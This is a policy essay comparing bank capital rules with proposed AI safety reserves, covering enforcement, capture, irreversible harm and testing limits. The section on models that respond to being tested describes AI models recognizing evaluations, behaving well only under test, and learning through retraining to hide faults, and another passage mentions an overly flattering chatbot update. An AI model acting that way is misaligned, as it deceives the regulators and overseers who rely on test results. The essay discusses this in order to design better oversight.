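The European Union has the clearest legal powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, and require a company to restrict or recall one. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. But the law mainly covers models on the European market, so it may not apply to a model that a company uses only internally in California.

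The US government has shown that it can stop a model, though clumsily. In June 2026 it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. According to Claims Journal, both companies thought these demands were excessive for the problems officials had found. Whether or not they were right, they had no published standard to argue from. Export law concerns who gets access to a technology, so it would be an awkward basis for an order to stop training.

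Other US powers are weaker. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, which might include a company that advertised an audit it never had. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million, or about 16 minutes of Anthropic's revenue, for each violation of SB 53.

To deter a company from missing a required safety share, the expected penalty would have to at least match the money the company frees up by falling short. As a rough calculation, Anthropic recently spent about $22 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, so falling one percentage point short would free about $220 million for other uses. A $1 million fine would be too small to deter that. A fine of 3% of revenue would be nearly $1 billion, and would deter the company if it saw at least a 23% chance of having to pay. Neither law sets a safety share today, so a legislature would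 have to create both the requirement and the penalty.

### How capital rules weaken in calm years

If a government enacted these rules, experience with bank capital suggests they would come under pressure to be loosened as soon as memories of the last disaster faded.

In July 2023, a few months after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, US regulators proposed raising capital requirements at the largest banks by about 19%. Banks campaigned against the plan, including with television advertisements, and in September 2024 Barr outlined a version with an increase of about 9%. Regulators adopted neither. By June 2026, Barr calculated that recent rules and proposals would cut the requirement to 6% below its 2023 level. The three estimates don't cover exactly the same rules, but they clearly show a shift towards lower requirements.

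The banks have serious arguments. The existing rules count some risks twice, once in the risk weights and again in the stress test. US surcharges are higher than the international standard for several banks. Strict rules can also push lending toward investment funds that supervisors know less about. The $60 billion that Barr says the cuts would free could support $500 billion of new loans if banks had to fund 12% of each company loan with capital.

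Opponents doubt that it would. Large banks recently paid out record amounts to shareholders, which suggests that a shortage of capital isn't holding back their lending. Mendez (2026), in *New capital proposals set the banking industry on a dangerous course*, sees similarities to past turmoil in credit markets. Barr's $60 billion estimate equals about 8% of the losses in this year's stress test, though the test covered 32 banks and the estimate covers eight.

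The 2023 proposal may have been too strict, in which case dropping it was a correction. The changes to the coverage rules are harder to explain that way. In 2018, Congress raised the size at which a bank automatically faced the toughest supervision from $50 billion of assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had lobbied for a higher threshold, had about $209 billion when it failed. *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (Bautzer, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the Federal Reserve would soon move its thresholds again, and that banks hoped it would link them to economic growth. Indexing is reasonable in itself, since inflation otherwise gradually brings smaller banks under the rules. An AI spending threshold would also need indexing, but to a measure that rises faster.

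AI rules would probably erode faster than bank rules. When a safety rule works, years pass without a disaster, and the rule looks less necessary each year. Developers can also argue that the rule helps China or, often correctly, that last year's rule doesn't fit this year's models. A legislature could write a small minimum into law and let the regulator adjust only the requirements above it. It could also require any official who loosens a rule to publish an estimate of the added risk. Writing too much into law would be a mistake, though, as the outdated model at Fannie Mae's regulator showed.

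### Capture and the cost of compliance

Regulators can also go easy on companies without any change in the rules. An examiner may hope for a job at the company, or come to share its staff's views after years of working with them. Close supervision makes both more likely, because supervisors use their own judgment and do much of their work in secret. Bank regulators try to limit this risk by rotating examiners, requiring a gap before they join a bank they supervised, and comparing several banks on the same question. With five to ten developers, AI examiners would have few places to rotate to, and the best-paid jobs in the field would all be at the companies they examine.

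Large companies may welcome regulation, because much of its cost is the same whatever a company's size. If reports, audits and drills cost $50 million a year, that is about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate, but half the budget of a start-up that spends $100 million. A 30-day review hurts a company with two months of cash far more than it hurts Google. Hassabis's plan won praise from the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX, who rarely agree. They may have liked it because it was sensible or because their companies could all afford it. Steele warns against rules that protect today's leading companies and their investors from competition at the public's expense.

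A high spending threshold is the simplest protection for small companies, and Ball and Ramakrishnan count it among the main advantages of their approach. But it shouldn't exempt companies from every requirement. A start-up below the threshold could skip the drills, the bond and the safety share, but still have to report serious incidents and test any model that crossed the raw compute minimum. Taxpayers could fund those tests so that the cost doesn't fall on the companies least able to afford it.

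## Where AI risk differs from bank losses

Even if a government applied its rules to the right companies and enforced them, a safety reserve might not do for AI what capital does for banks. Capital works partly because of other features of banking, such as books that accountants can check and a central bank that can lend in a panic. AI developers have only weak versions of these, or none.

### Compute cannot cancel a loss

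Bank capital can absorb loan losses because both are sums of money. When the example bank lost 4.5 on its loans, its capital fell from 8 to 3.5. A reserve of safety compute cannot absorb harm this way because the two are not in the same unit. If a developer has set aside a million chip-hours for safety research and its model helps criminals shut down a hospital, the chip-hours do not reduce the harm to the patients.

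Reserved compute can still shorten the harm. In the scenario with the faulty model, 10 break-ins a day continued for the six weeks that a permanent fix took. If researchers used reserved compute to find the fix in three weeks, they would prevent 210 of those 420 break-ins. But compute could not undo the roughly 233 others that happened before the company restricted the model. The company would also need to be able to redirect the compute at once, which might mean stopping other safety projects.

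Bonds and insurance avoid the problem of units when money can make up for the harm.

### What capital has achieved in banking

Absorbing losses may be the most valuable thing bank capital does. In *Bank Capital Redux*, Jordà, Richter and colleagues (2017) measured capital as a share of total assets, without risk weights, in the banking systems of 17 advanced economies from 1870 to 2015. The average fell from around 30% in the late nineteenth century to between 5% and 10% after the Second World War, and has stayed in that range.

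The data showed no sign that countries whose banks had more capital suffered fewer crises. If anything, two extra points of capital went with a 0.34 percentage point higher chance of a crisis. Fast growth in lending was a much better warning. When loans had grown by an extra two points of national output a year over five years, the chance of a crisis was 1.6 percentage points higher, a large increase given that crises happened in about one year in twenty.

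Capital may still prevent some crises. Banks may raise more of it when they are taking more risk, which would hide its effect. Jordà and colleagues tried to allow for this by controlling for house prices, bank share returns and other signs of risk, and the result hardly changed. When they looked only at the differences in capital that past profits could explain, more capital went with fewer crises, but only weakly.

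Bankers and investors may become too optimistic during booms, and having more to lose does not restrain people who see no danger. Similarly, a developer that sincerely believed its model was safe could post a large bond, expect to get it back, and release the model.

Capital made a much bigger difference after a crisis had begun. The table shows the average change in national output per person since the start of a recession:

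| Years since the start | Ordinary recession | Financial crisis, banks with above-average capital | Financial crisis, banks with below-average capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.8% | −3.2% | −3.0% |
| 2 | −0.2% | −3.3% | −5.0% |
| 3 | +2.1% | −1.6% | −5.5% |
| 4 | +3.8% | +1.2% | −5.6% |
| 5 | +5.3% | +2.2% | −4.2% |

In the first year, capital made almost no difference. By the fifth, output per person was about 6 percentage points higher where banks had started with more capital, probably because those banks could start lending again sooner.

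*Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) is more positive about prevention. It uses the accounts of about 37,000 US banks from 1863 to 2024, more than 5,000 of which failed. Banks with more capital were less likely to fail, and weakness at individual banks also helped to predict waves of failures. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because capital can protect a bank from its own bad loans without stopping a boom that weakens every bank at once. *Failing Banks* also measures weakness mainly through profits, so it does not directly test the capital ratio.

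### Harm that allows no recovery

Investors can put new money into a weak bank, and most people who lose their jobs in a recession eventually find others. Even in the worst column of the table, output has begun to recover by the fifth year. If an AI catastrophe killed most people or permanently ended human control of AI, there would be no recovery for a reserve to speed up. Smaller harms can be irreversible too. A developer cannot take back a stolen copy of its model or one it has published for download.

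For such harms, a reserve cannot absorb the loss or pay for the repair. It is useful only if it prevents the harm, a benefit that Jordà and colleagues could not find for bank capital. This seems to me a more serious problem for AI reserves than any difficulty with the formulas.

Reserves could still help with AI risk because most AI harm so far has been reversible. OpenAI, for example, withdrew an update that made ChatGPT too flattering within days. A safety share also pays for research before anything goes wrong, so it doesn't depend on owners' fear of losing money. A regulator could use money pledged in advance for harm that a company can repair or compensate. For irreversible harm, a requirement has to apply before the step that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model or training a much more capable one.

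Jordà and colleagues suggest that to have fewer crises, governments may need to act directly on lending growth and on banks' reliance on short-term borrowing. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to limit how fast developers make models more capable or give them new powers.

### Books that have to balance

A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital, so a single wrong figure usually throws off the balance. Correia and colleagues used this rule to find scanning errors when they digitized bank statements from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Mehta accepts that AI has no equivalent rule to check figures against. If the company behind Model X reported a robustness score of 0.72 instead of 0.62, no other number in its report would have to change. Without such a check, a reserve is weaker evidence for outsiders, and it is harder to decide how large the reserve should be.

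A bank's books can balance even when they are badly wrong. Before the United States had deposit insurance, the officials who wound up failed national banks recovered an average of 52% of the stated value of the assets. At that rate, a bank with stated assets of 100 and debts of 92 would leave its creditors 40 short. The failure itself may have destroyed some of the value, but Correia and colleagues think most of these banks were insolvent before they failed.

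Compute is the part of an AI company most like a balance sheet, because the chip-hours for every use have to add up to the total. A missing block of compute is therefore easier to notice, but the totals don't show whether a company has relabelled capability research as safety work.

Banks also have a long record of losses. In the US data, a bank among the worst 5% for both profits and reliance on expensive borrowing had a more than 25% chance of failing within three years. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an AI model with a poor score.

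The record is much thinner for crises that affect a whole banking system. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) cites a database in which a typical OECD country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43. It adds that regulators usually learn which data they needed after the crisis has started. In 2008, they needed to know how banks had packaged risky mortgages into complex securities, but no authority could see that whole market. Barr likewise urged humility in 2022 about predicting how the next crisis would unfold. An AI catastrophe has more in common with a systemic crisis than with the failure of one bank, so AI regulators would be relying on the weaker part of banking's record.

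Simple measures can still be useful. *Predicting bank failures* (Yang, 2016) examined 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the plain leverage ratio predicted failure better than the risk-weighted ratio for large banks. For smaller banks, both ratios mattered.

### No lender of last resort

Bank capital does not have to cover every possible loss, because governments and central banks can also support banks. A central bank can create as much money as frightened depositors demand. OMFIF's *Bank capital* (2024) gives two reasons why the bank failures of March 2023 did not lead to a crisis like that of 2008. Banks had more capital than before, and US authorities quickly extended deposit insurance and supplied central bank money, so stronger firms had the chance to buy the failing ones.

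In banking, the state covers part of the loss. Mehta points out that no equivalent exists once a misaligned AI system has spread. An AI reserve would have to absorb the whole loss. A government also couldn't count on a healthy rival to take over, because a trick that gets around the restrictions on one company's AI agent may also work on its competitors' agents. Developers use similar designs, training data, cloud providers and software tools.

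The closest substitute in Mehta's scheme is a set of standing response groups, one each for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models. Government evaluators and outside experts would serve on them, along with some developers' staff, who would step aside when their own company was involved. Each group would agree in advance on what to do first.

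Such groups would have limited capacity, more like a fire brigade than a central bank. They could contain a fault they reached early, but two large incidents in the same week might overwhelm them. A government could strengthen them with spare compute and the legal power to order a cloud provider to cut off a model. It would need to arrange this before the first emergency, just as Congress provided the money behind the 2009 stress test before regulators published the results.

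### Share prices and insurance as warnings

Lenders and shareholders reassess a bank's risk every day, so a supervisor can learn something from market prices between reports. Mehta wrote in July that nothing similar existed for AI developers. Anthropic's November listing now provides a partial substitute. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), the company raised a record $81.3 billion, compared with $75 billion in SpaceX's June listing.

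These prices cover the industry unevenly. SpaceX's value also depends on rockets and satellites. OpenAI has no daily share price because it ruled out a listing in 2026, citing safety as a reason, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026).

Share prices are also a poor measure of catastrophic risk. Suppose investors learn that the chance of a disaster that would wipe out a $100 billion developer has risen from 1% to 2%. Because of limited liability, the company's value should fall by about $1 billion, whether the disaster would cost society $200 billion or $20 trillion. A 1% fall is easy to miss. By comparison, Anthropic's shares opened 34% above their offer price on their first day of trading, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). If a developer cut its safety work to move faster,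 its shares might even rise.

Interest rates would be more informative. Someone who lends to a developer at 6% earns 6% however well the company does, but can lose everything if it fails, so the rate depends mainly on what could go wrong. Insurance premiums and catastrophe bonds also cover some harm to outsiders. But insurers struggle to price the risk, and when they exclude AI losses for everyone, their premiums don't show which developer is the most dangerous.

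Without good price signals, outsiders have less evidence about a developer, and executives who own shares have less reason to worry about a distant disaster. However, the signals in banking were never very good. *Bank Capital*, a study of banks in several countries, found that differences in capital did not affect later share returns before the 2008 crisis, only once it had begun. Jordà and colleagues found that bank shares usually did well in the years before a crisis, and Correia and colleagues found that depositors were often slow to notice trouble. AI regulators therefore lack a warning that often came too late to be much help in banking.

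### Weeks instead of years

Failing banks tend to decline slowly. In the modern US data, bad loans rise by about 10 percentage points over the five years before a failure, and capital falls by about 8% of assets. A supervisor who receives quarterly reports has about 20 chances to notice the decline.

Mehta expects AI capabilities to change over weeks to a few quarters. If a dangerous capability emerged within three months, a regulator relying on quarterly reports would have one chance to notice it. Banks can get a year's notice when the countercyclical buffer rises, but a tighter requirement for AI companies with that much notice would take effect nine months too late. Evidence of readiness would also go out of date quickly. A company that passed a drill in January might be running different models on different systems by June.

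Some rules can adjust without a new decision, such as a safety share tied to current compute or Mehta's dangerous-capability thresholds.

Speed can also help regulators, because evidence of faults builds up much faster with AI models than with loans. A bank may wait months to learn that a borrower has stopped paying. At 10 million tasks a day, the fault in the invented developer's model appeared 100 times a day. But a fault that occurs once in 10 billion tasks would appear, on average, once in nearly three years.

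### Models that respond to being tested

An AI model may recognize a test and behave differently, whereas a mortgage does not change when a regulator runs it through a hypothetical recession. In banking, the people adapt. Bankers reported low risk on loans whose capital requirements depended on their own estimates, and Danielsson and Uthemann apply Goodhart's law to financial rules in general. AI companies can adapt in this way too.

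When bankers are too optimistic, borrowers' defaults eventually show it. A model that behaves well only during tests might show no sign of the problem until it did something serious. Retraining could make the problem harder to detect. In an example with invented numbers, 100 versions of a model fail a test and the company retrains each one until it passes. Retraining removes the fault in 80 of them, and the other 20 learn to hide it. The regulator sees 100 passes and could not identify the 20 by repeating the same test. Mehta notes that the evidence of deceptive behavior surviving safety training comes from proof-of-concept experiments, and that researchers have not established how far it applies to the models companies deploy.

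A passed test is therefore weaker evidence about a model than about a loan portfolio. Regulators can partly make up for this by relying less on the model's behavior in tests. They could have experts examine its internal workings, compare its test behavior with records of ordinary use, and run drills that test the staff.

### False assurance

The strongest objection to bank-style rules for AI is that they could give false assurance. A company could meet every ratio and pass every test while its models remained dangerous. Mehta anticipated this objection, writing that the scores are "estimates layered on estimates", that progress may be too fast for the kind of judgment bank supervisors use, and that the US agency that would run the scheme is not inclined to enforce it.

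A test that finds real problems can still do harm if it makes customers trust the remaining developers too much. Suppose 2 of 20 equally large developers could not withdraw a dangerous model. A drill exposes one of them, and the regulator stops it from selling its models, which halves the expected harm. If customers then trust the remaining developers with twice as many critical tasks, the expected harm returns to its original level. If they trust them with three times as many, it is 50% higher than it would have been without the drill. Trust in a bank's test result can be misplaced too. Dexia, for example, passed its stress test a few months before it collapsed. Jordà and colleagues warn against taking comfort from rising capital ratios for a similar reason.

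Mehta answers that a pilot could correct or refute the scores, but that requires the coordinator to state in advance what result would count against a score. For example, a pilot could follow two groups of models that do the same amount of work, one above the robustness floor of 0.75 and one below it. If the score didn't predict incidents, minor incidents should divide about evenly between the groups, and the low-scoring group would have 20 or more of the first 30 only about 5% of the time. If the split was still even after several hundred incidents, the coordinator should abandon the score.

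No pilot could check the scores against catastrophes in this way. If ten developers each had a 5.8% chance each year of causing one, there would still be a 5% chance that none of them would cause one in five years. Mehta's answer works for faults that are frequent and visible. To apply it to catastrophes, a regulator would have to assume that models with many small incidents are also more likely to cause a huge one, but a model that was hiding its aims might have very few small incidents.

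### Banks began with poor measures too

Regulators might never have obtained good measures of bank risk if they had waited for them. US national banks have had to report their balance sheets since 1863. The early reports were crude because banks did not have to include income statements, and loose rules on bad loans kept their capital from falling as soon as borrowers stopped paying.

These crude reports were still surprisingly informative. Using data from before deposit insurance, Correia and colleagues built a simple model that estimates each bank's chance of failing within a year. When a bank that was about to fail is compared with one that was not, both picked at random, the model gives the failing bank the higher risk 86% of the time. With modern data, the figure is between 90% and 95%. The results were nearly as good when the economists predicted failures using only earlier data, though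 they did have the benefit of modern statistics.

Mehta makes a similar argument about links between companies. Bank regulators needed decades of reports before they could measure how closely the largest banks were connected, and an AI coordinator could not measure shared weaknesses until developers began to report them. One early sign of a shared weakness might be the same trick getting past two developers' safeguards in one reporting period.

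This is a good argument for requiring reports early, but a weaker one for attaching heavy penalties to the first scores. Banking's measures improved because banks failed often. Nearly a fifth of the national banks that existed between 1863 and 1934 failed, and the country survived each failure. AI has only a handful of frontier developers, and nobody would want its measures to improve the same way, through thousands of failures.

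The evidence would have to come from small incidents and near misses instead. When a bank failed, the officials recorded the cause, the deposits that remained and how much the receiver eventually recovered. A useful AI record would need similar detail, including the model's scores before the incident, what went wrong and how long the company took to correct it.
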